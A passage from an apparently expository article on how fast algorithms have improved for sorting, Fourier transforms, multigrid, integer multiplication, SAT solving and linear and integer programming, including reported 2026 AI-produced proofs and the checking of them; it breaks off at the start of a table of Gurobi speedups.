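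Programmers also reduced the number of trips to main memory. A simple merge sort of a billion numbers goes through the data 30 times. If the processor's cache holds a million numbers, the program can sort blocks of that size there in one pass, which leaves about 1,000 sorted blocks. Merging them 32 at a time takes two more passes. The program makes almost as many comparisons as before, since finding the smallest of 32 items takes about five, but it goes through the data three times instead of 30.

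Real lists are often partly sorted, and some algorithms exploit this. Timsort, which Tim Peters wrote for Python in 2002, finds stretches already in order and merges them. It needs 999,999 comparisons for a million items already in order, and about 4 million if they form eight ordered stretches of equal length. The lower bound still holds, because it applies to lists that could be in any of the n! orders.

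The largest recent gains in sorting come from vector instructions, which handle 8 or 16 numbers at once. In 2022 Mark Blacher, Joachim Giesen, Peter Sanders and Jan Wassenberg reported that their program vqsort was up to 20 times as fast as the sorts in standard libraries. This result applies to plain numbers, and an older processor without wide vector instructions would gain much less. Library sorts also use short fixed routines to sort a handful of items, and AI search found a few of these routines.

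### The Fourier transform: forty years for a few percent

The Fourier transform rewrites a signal, such as a sound recording, as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Each of the n outputs depends on all n inputs, so the direct calculation takes n² multiplications. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, an idea that Carl Friedrich Gauss had used around 1805. The algorithm transforms the even-numbered and odd-numbered inputs separately, then combines the two results in n steps. It splits each half in the same way, which gives log₂ n rounds of n steps, or n log₂ n steps in total. For 1,024 samples, this is 10,240 steps instead of about a million.

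Later reductions in the amount of arithmetic were small. In 1968 R. Yavne reached 4n log₂ n − 6n + 8 additions and multiplications, or 34,824 for 1,024 samples. That record stood until 2004, when James Van Buskirk posted a program that used slightly fewer operations. In 2007 Steven Johnson and Matteo Frigo published a method that needs 33,968 for the same size, a saving of 2.5 percent. The leading term of its operation count is (34/9)n log₂ n, so the saving can't exceed about 5.6 percent for any input size.

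A 1973 proof by Jacques Morgenstern explains part of this. It covers algorithms in which each step adds two quantities, each multiplied by a constant no larger than 1 in magnitude, as in the Cooley–Tukey method. The proof uses the determinant, which measures how much a calculation stretches volume. Each step can at most double the largest determinant formed by any n of the computed quantities, and the Fourier transform of n samples has a determinant of size n^(n/2), so any such algorithm needs at least (n/2) log₂ n steps. For 1,024 samples that is 5,120, half of what the Cooley–Tukey method takes. The proof doesn't cover algorithms that use larger constants, so the n log n lower bound remained a conjecture for algorithms in general.

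Better use of the hardware sped up the Fourier transform far more than the arithmetic savings did. FFTW, a library that Frigo and Johnson released in 1997, times different ways of splitting the transform on the user's machine and keeps the fastest. Srinivas Chellappa, Franz Franchetti and Markus Püschel later found that the best available code on an Intel computer was more than ten times faster than a textbook program, although both did about the same amount of arithmetic.

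In 2012 Haitham Hassanieh, Piotr Indyk, Dina Katabi and Eric Price needed far fewer than n log n steps by solving a narrower problem, in which only k of the n frequencies are present. In the simplest case their method takes on the order of k log n steps. For a million samples and 100 frequencies, that is about 2,000 steps instead of 20 million, ignoring constant factors. The method reads only some of the samples, so it does not work for an arbitrary signal.

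### Multigrid: as fast as writing the answer down

Poisson's equation describes, for example, the steady temperature inside an object with known heat sources. To solve it for a cube, a program places a grid of n points along each side and requires the temperature at each point to equal the average of its six neighbours plus a term for any heat source. This gives n³ equations with n³ unknowns. The table shows the usual milestones, with constant factors left out.

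| Year | Method | Growth rate | Steps for n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Gaussian elimination | n⁷ | 4.4 trillion |
| 1950 | successive over-relaxation | n⁴ log n | 101 million |
| 1971 | conjugate gradients | n^3.5 log n | 13 million |
| 1984 | full multigrid | n³ | 262,000 |

The number of steps fell by a factor of about 17 million in 37 years, an improvement of 57 percent a year. Multigrid takes dozens of steps per grid point, so the real gain at this size is smaller, probably a factor of a few hundred thousand. The dates are also approximate, because Radii Fedorenko described the basic idea in the early 1960s.

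Gaussian elimination removes the unknowns one at a time, which turns many of the matrix's zeros into nonzero numbers. The other methods start from a guess and improve it. Repeatedly replacing each value by the average of its neighbours quickly removes errors that jump from point to point, but it barely reduces errors that vary smoothly across the cube, because each round of averaging carries information only one point further.

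Multigrid moves the smooth errors to a grid with half as many points per side, where they look more jagged and averaging works again. It repeats this on ever coarser grids and then carries the corrections back. Each grid has an eighth as many points as the one before, so all the grids together take 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + …, or about 1.14, times as much work as the finest. Full multigrid also starts on the coarsest grid, so each finer grid begins with a good first guess. A fixed number of sweeps then makes the remaining error about as small as the error from approximating the problem on a grid.

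No method can improve on the n³ growth rate if the user wants the temperature at every point. The constant factor can't shrink much further either. Achi Brandt, who developed multigrid into a practical method in the 1970s, argued that a well-designed version should need less than ten times the work of evaluating the equations once.

Multigrid can still improve on parallel machines. The program has to go through the grids in order, and the coarsest grids have so few points that nearly all the processors in a million-processor machine are idle while it works on them. Users can also save work by placing points only where the temperature changes quickly, which reduces the number of points but not the steps per point.

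### Integer multiplication: from n² to n log n

The method taught in school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. For two numbers of a billion digits each, that takes nearly 32 years at a billion operations a second, according to CNRS News. Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* that a 23-year-old student found a faster method in 1960, after mathematicians had believed for millennia that none existed.

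The student was Anatoly Karatsuba. He split one number into a front half a and a back half b, and the other into c and d, so that the product could be computed from ac, bd and the sum ad + bc. He obtained the sum as (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, which takes only one multiplication beyond ac and bd. Three half-length multiplications therefore replace four, much as Strassen's seven later replaced eight, and applying the same step to the smaller multiplications gives a growth rate of n^1.585.

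In 1971 Schönhage and Strassen treated the digits of each number as the coefficients of a polynomial. Like the 9/4 method for matrices, their method multiplies the two polynomials by multiplying their values at many points. It uses Fourier transforms to convert between coefficients and values. The values are also long numbers, so it multiplies them the same way, and about log log n nested levels bring the total to n log n log log n. They conjectured that the best possible growth rate was n log n.

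Martin Fürer replaced the log log n factor in 2007 with K^(log* n), where K is a constant and log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n before the result is 1 or less. Harvey and van der Hoeven proved a version with K = 4 in *Faster integer multiplication using short lattice vectors* (2019). They then removed the factor in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* (2021) by converting the problem into multidimensional Fourier transforms that need mostly additions and few multiplications.

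The table applies these growth rates to two numbers of a billion digits at a billion steps a second, again ignoring constant factors.

| Published | Researchers | Growth rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | school method | n² | 32 years |
| 1960s | Karatsuba | n^1.585 | 2 days |
| 1971 | Schönhage and Strassen | n log n log log n | 2 minutes |
| 2019 | Harvey and van der Hoeven | n log n × 4^(log* n) | 8.5 hours |
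| 2021 | Harvey and van der Hoeven | n log n | 30 seconds |

At this size the 2019 formula is about 200 times worse than the one from 1971. Ignoring constant factors, it becomes better only when n exceeds 2^(2^4096). Henry (2025) estimates that the 2021 algorithm becomes worthwhile only at sizes above 2^(1729^12), an exponent of about 7 × 10³⁸. Libraries such as GMP, a standard package for arithmetic on long numbers, use the school method for short inputs, Karatsuba's method and its relatives for longer ones, and a version of Schönhage and Strassen's for the longest.

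Harvey and van der Hoeven proved only the upper half of the 1971 conjecture. The lower half remained open, because nobody had shown that an ordinary algorithm needs more than on the order of n steps, the time it takes to read the input. The evidence that n log n steps are necessary was indirect. In 1974 Michael Paterson, Michael Fischer and Albert Meyer proved this lower bound for machines that must write each digit of the answer before reading the next digits of the inputs. In 2019 Peyman Afshani and colleagues proved that Boolean circuits, fixed networks of logic gates, need on the order of n log n gates if a well-known conjecture about sending data through networks is true.

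### The claim to go below n log n

OpenAI's October release includes a manuscript on integer multiplication, dated 23 September 2026, and one on the Fourier transform, dated 25 September. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that both problems can be solved in less than n log n time, which he calls a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. He gives the new running time as n times log n to the power 0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's".

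For numbers with a billion digits, the new factor would reduce the count by far less than one part in a billion. Halving the work would require an n so large that its logarithm had trillions of digits. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use. According to a summary that thezvi reproduces, the multiplication result is probably the most shocking in the release but isn't practical.

Because the saving is so small, the machine model matters. An algorithm may need more steps on one kind of machine than on another, and the extra steps could easily exceed the saving. According to Lean's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, the 2021 theorem counts steps on a multitape Turing machine, an idealised computer with a fixed number of linear tapes. Aaronson gives the new running time without specifying a machine model.

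The claim also has to be consistent with the earlier conditional results. If the multiplication algorithm could be turned into a circuit of the same size, the conjecture about networks would be false. But the usual conversion makes the circuit larger by a logarithmic factor, so the algorithm and the conjecture could both be correct. An exact Fourier transform below n log n would have to violate one of Morgenstern's assumptions, for example by using very large constants. Checking how the manuscripts avoid these obstacles would be a quick first test of whether the proofs are plausible.

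The release as a whole had received little checking by 10 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of its 372 problems, but nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. OpenAI had withdrawn the three algebraic geometry manuscripts and repaired 14 proofs. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics. Aaronson wrote that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised more Lean proofs. It acknowledged that proofs without a formal check may contain errors, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Until specialists rework the multiplication proof, as they did with the 9/4 bound on matrix multiplication, n log n remains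 the best established growth rate.

### Constant factors and believed limits

After the growth rates for sorting and the Fourier transform had settled, better use of hardware produced speedups of roughly two to twenty times. The largest sorting gain, a factor of 20, averages at most 13 percent a year counted from 1997, when David Musser published the method behind the usual C++ sort. The methods that preceded multigrid improved more than four times as fast while growth rates were still falling. The later gains in sorting and the Fourier transform also depend on new hardware, because once programmers have adapted a method to a processor, progress is slow until a processor with a different design arrives.

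Someone looking only at operation counts would therefore have concluded too early that progress on the Fourier transform had ended. Once the growth rate stops changing, measured running times are the better guide to progress.

A proven limit comes with assumptions that anyone can check, such as that a sorting algorithm only compares items. The obvious way to look for further gains is to change an assumption, as counting sort and the sparse Fourier transform do. A limit that is only believed rests mainly on failed attempts to do better, and it can be wrong in either direction. If OpenAI's proofs are right, the expected exponent of 2 for matrix multiplication was too optimistic and the expected n log n for integer multiplication was too pessimistic. Neither error would have misled anyone about the speed of working programs, which depends on constant factors at the sizes people use.

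## Boolean satisfiability: solver gains and the supposed worst-case limit

Programs for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), called solvers, have been getting faster for a long time, and the supposed limit on them concerns the hardest possible inputs, which rarely come up in practice. The task is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can take values that satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition, or clause, lists alternatives joined by "or", such as "a, or not b, or c", and at least one of them has to be true. In 3-SAT, each clause has at most three alternatives. Chip designers use solvers to look for errors. They write clauses that describe the circuit and add one that is true only if its output is wrong. If no assignment of values satisfies all the clauses, the design is correct.

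A program that tries every assignment needs up to 2^n attempts for n variables, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

### Backtracking and learned clauses

Solvers of the early 1990s used backtracking search. The program guesses a value for one variable and works out the consequences: when only one alternative in a clause can still be true, it makes that alternative true. After a contradiction, it undoes its latest guess and tries the other value. Suppose a problem includes these four clauses:

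- not a, or not d, or e
- not a, or not d, or not e
- not a, or d, or f
- not a, or d, or not f

The program guesses that a is true, picks values for b and c, which occur only in other clauses, and then guesses that d is true. The first clause now requires e to be true and the second requires it to be false, so this is a dead end. If d is false, the last two clauses require f to be both true and false. The guess that a is true causes both dead ends, but the program goes back to its latest remaining guess, c, changes it, and runs into the same two dead ends. It reaches eight dead ends before it reconsiders a. With 20 irrelevant variables between a and d, it would reach about two million.

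Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) analyses each dead end. After the first one, the solver finds that the top two clauses can't both hold if a and d are true, so it adds the clause "not a, or not d". It then drops its guesses for b and c and returns to the point where it had set only a. The new clause makes d false, which leads to the contradiction over f. That contradiction depends on a alone, so the solver records that a is false. The solver reaches only two dead ends, however many irrelevant variables there are.

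João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced clause learning in their solver Grasp in 1996. Chaff, released in 2001, made it much faster. It tracks only two alternatives per clause, so setting a variable requires checking few clauses, and it prioritizes variables involved in recent contradictions when guessing. Nearly all leading solvers since then have used this design.

### Old and new solvers on old and new machines

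In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving*, Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider compared how solvers and hardware had each contributed to progress over about twenty years. They ran three old and three new solvers on a 1999 computer with 1.5 GB of memory and on a 2019 computer with 128 GB. Each solver had 900 seconds per problem on a set of 200 problems.

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
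|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old machine solved 94 problems on average, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 80. Fichte and his co-authors conclude that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware.

Old solvers on the old machine solved an average of 53 problems. New software alone added 41 and new hardware alone added 27, so if the gains simply added up, new solvers on the new machine would solve about 121. They solved 191, so about half of the total improvement appears only when both are new. MapleSat solved the fewest problems of the three new solvers on the old machine and the most on the new one, which suggests that recent solvers suit modern processors and large memories. The chess experiments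 couldn't isolate this adaptation effect. Part of the extra gain may come from the scoring, though, because two ordinary speedups can together bring many medium-hard problems within the time limit when neither does so alone.

The choice of problems probably favours the new solvers, because the problems come from contests in 2009 and 2012 and developers have often used them to tune their programs.

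### Whether progress has stalled since Chaff

*The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) aims to refute the claim that there had been "no major performance breakthrough" in SAT solving for close to two decades. It attributes the claim to a 2019 talk by Marques-Silva and to Sakallah in 2023. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since Marques-Silva and Sakallah wrote the solver Grasp, and Biere wrote several later competition-winning solvers, including CaDiCaL and Kissat.

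Biere and colleagues collected contest winners since 1992, along with other important solvers, repaired the old code and ran every solver on the same machines for up to 5,000 seconds per problem. The columns below give the number of problems solved from four years' contests, with the size of each set in brackets.

| Solver | 2002 set (100) | 2011 set (300) | 2020 set (400) | 2022 set (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
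| Chaff (2001) | 32 | 103 | 24 | 47 |
| BerkMin (2003) | 48 | 125 | 47 | 77 |
| MiniSat (2005) | 61 | 153 | 88 | 135 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 67 | 193 | 112 | 190 |
| Glucose (2012) | 71 | 213 | 139 | 201 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 74 | 203 | 162 | 205 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 74 | 217 | 179 | 237 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 76 | 229 | 228 | 266 |
| Kissat (2020) | 80 | 242 | 248 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | 80 | 249 | 277 | 281 |

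Grasp solved only 7 problems in the 2022 set, and the 1992 winner solved 14.

Solvers clearly kept improving after 2005, but whether the pace slowed depends on the benchmark set. The number of instances solved from the 2022 set rose by about 20 a year between Chaff in 2001 and MiniSat in 2008, then by about 6.5 a year from 2008 to 2022. The slowdown was similar or larger on the 2002 and 2011 sets. On the 2020 set, however, the yearly gain fell only from 12.6 to 11.8.

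The newest sets may favour the newest solvers, because contestants now submit many of the problems themselves. This doesn't account for all of the later gains, because the 2022 solver left 39 to 57 percent fewer problems unsolved than MiniSat from 2008 on each of the four sets, including the two that organisers put together by 2011.

The comparison puts the oldest programs at a disadvantage. Some had fixed limits on the length of a line or clause, and several still failed on large inputs after repairs. On the 2022 set, 102 of siege's 344 failures had some cause other than the time limit. All the solvers also ran on modern machines, which the time-leap results suggest gives new solvers an extra advantage. These problems affect comparisons with Chaff and its contemporaries much more than they affect the gains since 2008.

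Counting solved problems can also hide a speedup. The yearly fall in solving times that Grace found in the 2007 to 2011 contests adds up to a 2.3-fold speedup over four years. Yet Glucose, from 2012, solved only 11 more of the 400 problems in the 2022 set than MiniSat, from 2008. Hippke's method for chess engines would avoid this by giving the older program more time until it catches up.

Marques-Silva and Sakallah are right that no later step matched the arrival of clause learning. In the four years from Chaff to MiniSat, the number of problems solved on the 2022 set nearly tripled. From 2018 to 2022, it rose 19 percent on that set and 45 percent on the 2020 set. But many small changes have roughly halved the number of unsolved problems, so a lack of breakthroughs is poor evidence that solvers are near a limit. The museum's record ends in 2022, before AI agents began rewriting solvers.

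### The falling base and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

For 3-SAT, the best worst-case guarantees have the form bⁿ, where n is the number of variables, and better algorithms lower the base b. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Year | Researchers | Base | Steps for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | trying every assignment | 2 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1985 | Monien and Speckenmeyer | 1.618 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
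| 1999 | Schöning | 1.333 | 3.1 × 10¹² |
| 2011 | Hertli | 1.308 | 4.6 × 10¹¹ |

Schöning's and Hertli's algorithms make random choices. According to Kovacs-Deak (2021), Makino and colleagues reached a base of 1.3303 without randomness. The work required for 100 variables fell by a factor of about 250 million between 1985 and 1999, but by a factor of only about seven over the next twelve years. A curve fitted to these results would level off near 1.3.

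In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which the base can't fall all the way to 1. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) gives its original form: there is a constant c above zero such that no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps, ignoring factors polynomial in the input length. Hertli's algorithm takes about 2^(0.387n) steps. ETH doesn't set a specific lower limit on the base, so it would still hold if someone found an algorithm with a base of 1.0001.

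Theorists used ETH to derive limits for hundreds of other problems. For example, they showed that a fast enough algorithm for colouring a map-like network with three colours would also give a 3-SAT algorithm faster than ETH allows, so no such colouring algorithm can exist if ETH is true. These lower bounds depend on ETH, which nobody had proved.

### The October 2026 claim against the hypothesis

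On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had found a 3-SAT algorithm that makes ETH false. Anthropic published a separate refutation hours later. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The O hides a constant factor in the exponent. Because log log n grows more slowly than √log n, the exponent is a shrinking fraction of n. For every c above zero, the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn), which ETH rules out. The algorithms also do more than refuting ETH would require, since they count the solutions and work for any fixed clause length.

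*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates one of OpenAI's methods with the clauses "x or y" and "y or z". Five of the eight possible assignments satisfy both. A program can't count solutions for each clause separately and multiply, because the clauses share y. The method replaces y in the second clause with the mixture (1 − T)y + Tz, where T is adjustable. At T = 0 this is the original problem. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "z or z", so the clauses no longer overlap, and multiplying their separate counts gives 3 × 1 = 3. If a satisfied clause scores 1 and a broken one scores 0, the product of the two scores, summed over all assignments, is 5 − 2T. The program can compute the value and slope of this line at T = 1 and extend it back to T = 0, which gives the correct count of 5.

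Larger problems don't split so neatly at any value of T. The algorithm divides the variables into groups that share a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true. For each combination of summary values, it can count the groups separately. The total now follows a more complicated curve, which the algorithm reconstructs from its values and rates of change at several settings of T. Smaller groups take less time to count but need more summaries, and using fewer settings of T means computing more rates of change. The technical core of the proof keeps the total computation below any fixed exponential. An appendix to OpenAI's paper uses a different method to reach the slightly better running time above.

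### What reviewers have checked

OpenAI's model produced the proof on 16 October and the Lean check finished the next day, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). Szeider, of the time-leap experiment, expects the proof to survive review, but says people still have to check that the Lean statement matches the paper's. The Lean version confirms a slightly weaker running time than the paper's, but one that still refutes ETH, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Anthropic also supplied Lean files for its own proof.

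Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted ETH for years. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they said their involvement does not certify the result, and that OpenAI agreed to their request to release all the raw data. A note dated 28 October discusses a weaker hypothesis that could replace ETH. It is signed "ETH Group, UC San Diego" and probably comes from Impagliazzo and Paturi, who work there. Brunner and colleagues cite the note in November but mention no verdict on the proofs.

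Other specialists differ in how they treat the result. Brunner and colleagues write that ETH is false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), also from November, still describes both refutations as claims. A shared fatal error is unlikely because the two proofs were produced separately and each has a Lean version. However, "claimed" is more accurate until outsiders confirm the Lean statements.

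If ETH is false, most of the lower bounds built on it need only small changes. Brunner and colleagues show that a 1990 hypothesis by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis, because their exponent is only slightly smaller than n. For example, ETH implies that 3-SAT on formulas that can be drawn without crossing lines can't be solved with an exponent growing more slowly than √n. The older hypothesis rules out any exponent of n^(1/2−ε), which is almost as strong. But it can't support finer distinctions, such as whether a problem needs an exponent of n or n log n.

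The refutation would also, in theory, give faster algorithms for some other problems, including the search for a large set of points in a network with no links between them. It doesn't obviously help when the chosen points must form a connected group. *Monotone Local Search* explains that the natural formula for connectedness in a network of n points uses about n log n variables, and the extra log n factor cancels the gain.

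### Why working solvers need not become faster

The new running times improve on trying every assignment only for enormous inputs. Dias and Lima calculate that OpenAI's general bound does so beyond about 10³² variables if its hidden constant is 2, and beyond about 10¹²⁶ if it is 3. Even with a constant of 1, the bound would beat Hertli's 1.308ⁿ only beyond about 10⁷⁸ variables. Dias and Lima also worked out the constants in the appendix proof for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable. That proof's guarantee doesn't beat trying every assignment until the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the formula too large for any computer to store.

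Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, reduced the estimated size at which that algorithm overtakes the best known algorithms for general 3-SAT from 2^(2.2 trillion) variables to 2^(8.6 billion). In the easier case of counting solutions when there are as many clauses as variables, the estimate fell from 2^33,858 clauses to 2^420, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin, who wrote the paper with Claude models, argues that better constants can't bring the crossover point down to practical sizes. In his model, no algorithm built on the same general plan helps with general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. This barrier doesn't apply to OpenAI's algorithm, but he estimates that its crossover point is even larger than Anthropic's.

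Practical solvers don't depend on worst-case guarantees. A guarantee of 1.308ⁿ allows about 10¹¹⁶ steps for 1,000 variables, yet CDCL solvers routinely handle much larger industrial formulas. They succeed because those formulas have structure that learned clauses can exploit, and they can still fail on small formulas built to be hard. ETH therefore never limited the gains in the museum's tables. In an AFP interview published in The Standard as *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams said the refutation is "still a theoretical result", though he thinks it opens the way to much more efficient computing in many areas.

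## Linear and mixed-integer programming: slower gains on CPUs, new gains on GPUs

A linear programming solver looks for the best solution that meets a set of conditions, such as the cheapest airline schedule or the most profitable production plan, whereas a satisfiability solver looks for any solution that meets them. Companies have paid for linear programming software since the 1960s, and researchers can time surviving old versions against new ones. Speed gains were very large until about 2004 and much smaller for the next two decades. They have picked up again since about 2023, through a method that suits graphics processors (GPUs).

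### A two-variable example

A workshop makes desks and cabinets. A desk takes 6 hours of work and 1 litre of varnish and earns $500. A cabinet takes 4 hours and 2 litres and earns $400. The workshop has 24 hours and 6 litres. With x desks and y cabinets, the linear program is to make 500x + 400y as large as possible while keeping

6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, and x and y at least 0.

The best plan is 3 desks and 1.5 cabinets, which earns $2,100. If the workshop can sell only whole pieces, this becomes an integer program. If only some of the quantities have to be whole, it is a mixed-integer program. Rounding down to 3 desks and 1 cabinet earns $1,900, but the best whole-number plan is 4 desks and no cabinets, which earns $2,000. So rounding isn't reliable, and real problems have far too many combinations to try them all.

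### How the standard methods work

On a graph, the plans the workshop can carry out form a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1.5) and (0, 3). At least one corner is always a best plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at a corner, repeatedly moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner that earns more, and stops when no neighbour earns more. Here it goes from (0, 0) to (4, 0) and then to (3, 1.5).

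At each corner the program has to solve a system of equations. To do this quickly, it factorises the matrix of coefficients, writing it as a product of two triangular matrices. A variant called the dual simplex method is especially good at continuing from an old solution after someone adds a constraint, according to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

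Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, became practical after Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 work. They start inside the region and add a penalty that grows without limit near the edges. They find the best plan under this penalty, weaken the penalty and repeat, approaching the best corner from inside. They take few steps, but each one requires factorising a new large matrix. If the user needs an exact corner, a procedure called crossover moves the final plan to one.

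Branch-and-cut solves an integer program by solving a series of linear programs. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and gets 1.5 cabinets. It then splits the problem in two, requiring at most 1 cabinet in one branch and at least 2 in the other. With at least 2 cabinets, the workshop earns at most $1,800. With at most 1, the best plan is 3⅓ desks and 1 cabinet, for $2,067. Since 3⅓ is not a whole number, the solver splits this branch again. With at most 3 desks, the workshop earns at most $1,900. With at least 4, the best plan is 4 desks and no cabinets, for $2,000. No other branch contains a better plan, so the search ends.

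Cuts can make the branching unnecessary. Halving the condition on hours and adding the condition on varnish gives 4x + 4y ≤ 18, so x + y is at most 4.5. Since x and y must be whole numbers, x + y is at most 4. Adding this cut rules out the plan with 1.5 cabinets without ruling out any whole-number plan, and the linear program now gives 4 desks and no cabinets. Solvers also simplify the problem before they start and use heuristics to find good whole-number plans early, since a good plan lets them discard more branches.

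### The gains up to 2004

Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind the leading commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, describes a test of three CPLEX versions in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2017). The test used a production planning problem with 401,640 constraints and about 1.6 million variables. On the same 2 GHz Pentium 4, the 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59 seconds. CPLEX became about 43,500 times faster on this problem, equivalent to doubling its speed every year for 15 years.

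According to Bixby, many people in the mid-1980s thought linear programming software had progressed about as far as it could, even though nobody could solve an airline problem with 4,420 constraints. Interior-point methods then set a new standard, and simplex programs unexpectedly kept pace with them.

The gain on a single large problem overstates the typical gain. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier studies of CPLEX and adds a new comparison of the best solvers from around 2001 and 2020. The last column of the table below converts each gain to a yearly rate.

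| Period | Problem type | Solvers compared | Fixed-hardware gain | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2001 | linear | CPLEX | about 1,000 | 64% |
| 1997–2001 | linear | CPLEX | 2.3 | 23% |
| 2001–2020 | linear | best available | about 9 | 12% |
| 1991–2007 | mixed-integer | CPLEX | 68 | 30% |
| 1997–2002 | mixed-integer | CPLEX | about 12 | 64% |
| 2002–2012 | mixed-integer | CPLEX | 4.7 | 17% |
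| 2001–2020 | mixed-integer | best available | about 50 | 22% |

The gain again depends on problem size. Between 1997 and 2001, linear programs became 2.3 times faster to solve on average, but those with more than 500,000 constraints became over 20 times faster.

How researchers average the results matters even more. For integer programs, Bixby gives a 29,530-fold gain between the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, while a 2010 study by Andrea Lodi found a 68-fold gain between the same two versions. Bixby's chart accumulates the gains between successive versions. Lodi compared the two versions directly, with a limit of 30,000 seconds, and the 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the problems. The limit hides most of the gain on the other 85 percent, which probably explains much of the difference. Averages over many problems also make progress look smoother than it is on any single problem,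 as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* points out.

Some of the gains in integer programming came from old ideas. Researchers had been developing cuts since the 1950s, but commercial solvers relied mainly on branching until 1998, when CPLEX's developers worked through what Bixby calls the theoretical backlog. Once they had used up that backlog, the yearly rate of improvement fell from 64 percent to 17 percent.

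In the 2017 talk, Bixby said that practitioners considered linear programming a solved problem, but that "there has been little progress since 2004" and the subject needed more research. He estimated that slow linear programs held up about 2 percent of integer programs.

### Nine times and fifty times in twenty years

Koch and colleagues measured how much a user could gain by always choosing the best solver available. For each problem, they took the fastest result from the 2000 to 2003 versions of CPLEX, Xpress and, for linear programs, MOSEK. They compared it with the fastest result from the 2017 to 2020 versions of the same three product lines, plus Gurobi and COPT. They ran all the solvers on one modern desktop computer. To measure the hardware gain, they ran unchanged solver code on a Pentium III and on the modern computer, which was about 20 times faster.

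Over twenty years, that works out to about 16 percent a year from hardware, compared with 12 percent from better methods for linear programs and 22 percent for integer programs. The combined gains are about 180 times for linear programs and 1,000 times for integer programs.

The 50-fold figure for integer programs covers only the 105 of 339 problems that both generations solved within 24 hours. In MIPLIB 2017, a standard test library, none of the old solvers could solve 149 of the 240 problems within a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average on those 149, so the typical speedup on them is at least 830-fold. Because the 50-fold average leaves out these largest gains, it is an underestimate. The underestimate is much smaller for linear programs, because the old solvers solved 56 of 60 within a day.

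Koch and colleagues chose not to combine the two groups into one number because the result would depend on the time limit. On MIPLIB 2017, treating each unsolved problem as if it took exactly the time limit gives a gain of 37 times with a one-hour limit and 335 times with a 24-hour limit. Treating each as if it took ten times the limit, a common scoring rule called PAR-10, raises the 24-hour gain to 1,647 times.

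Other choices favour the new programs. They could use eight processor cores, while the old ones mostly used one, so part of the measured gain comes from parallel computing. Developers had also tuned the new programs on MIPLIB problems.

For integer programs, most of the progress came from avoiding branches. One problem took 28,354 branches and 32 hours on the Pentium III, but a single branch and under three seconds on the modern computer. The new solvers solved 25 of the 339 problems without branching, compared with two for the old ones. Processor makers have mainly added cores, which help a program explore many branches at once. Koch and colleagues note that better algorithms and better hardware therefore no longer reinforce each other.

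They also saw diminishing returns from both algorithms and computing power. Each new algorithmic idea helped a smaller share of problems, and only 14 problems took the old solvers between two and 24 hours, so more computing power alone would have solved few more. For linear programs they found little theoretical progress. In many cases no single algorithm was faster than before, but the best choice among the available ones was.

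### What vendors and independent tests show

With each release, Gurobi publishes its own figures for the average speedup over the previous version. The figures below come from its press release for version 10.0, its *Global MINLP Optimality, Plus More Performance Improvements* for 12.0, its *More Speed, More Ways to Solve* for 13.0 and its product page for 14.0.

| Version | Released | Linear programs | Integer programs | Integer programs over 100 seconds |
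|---|---|---|---|---|
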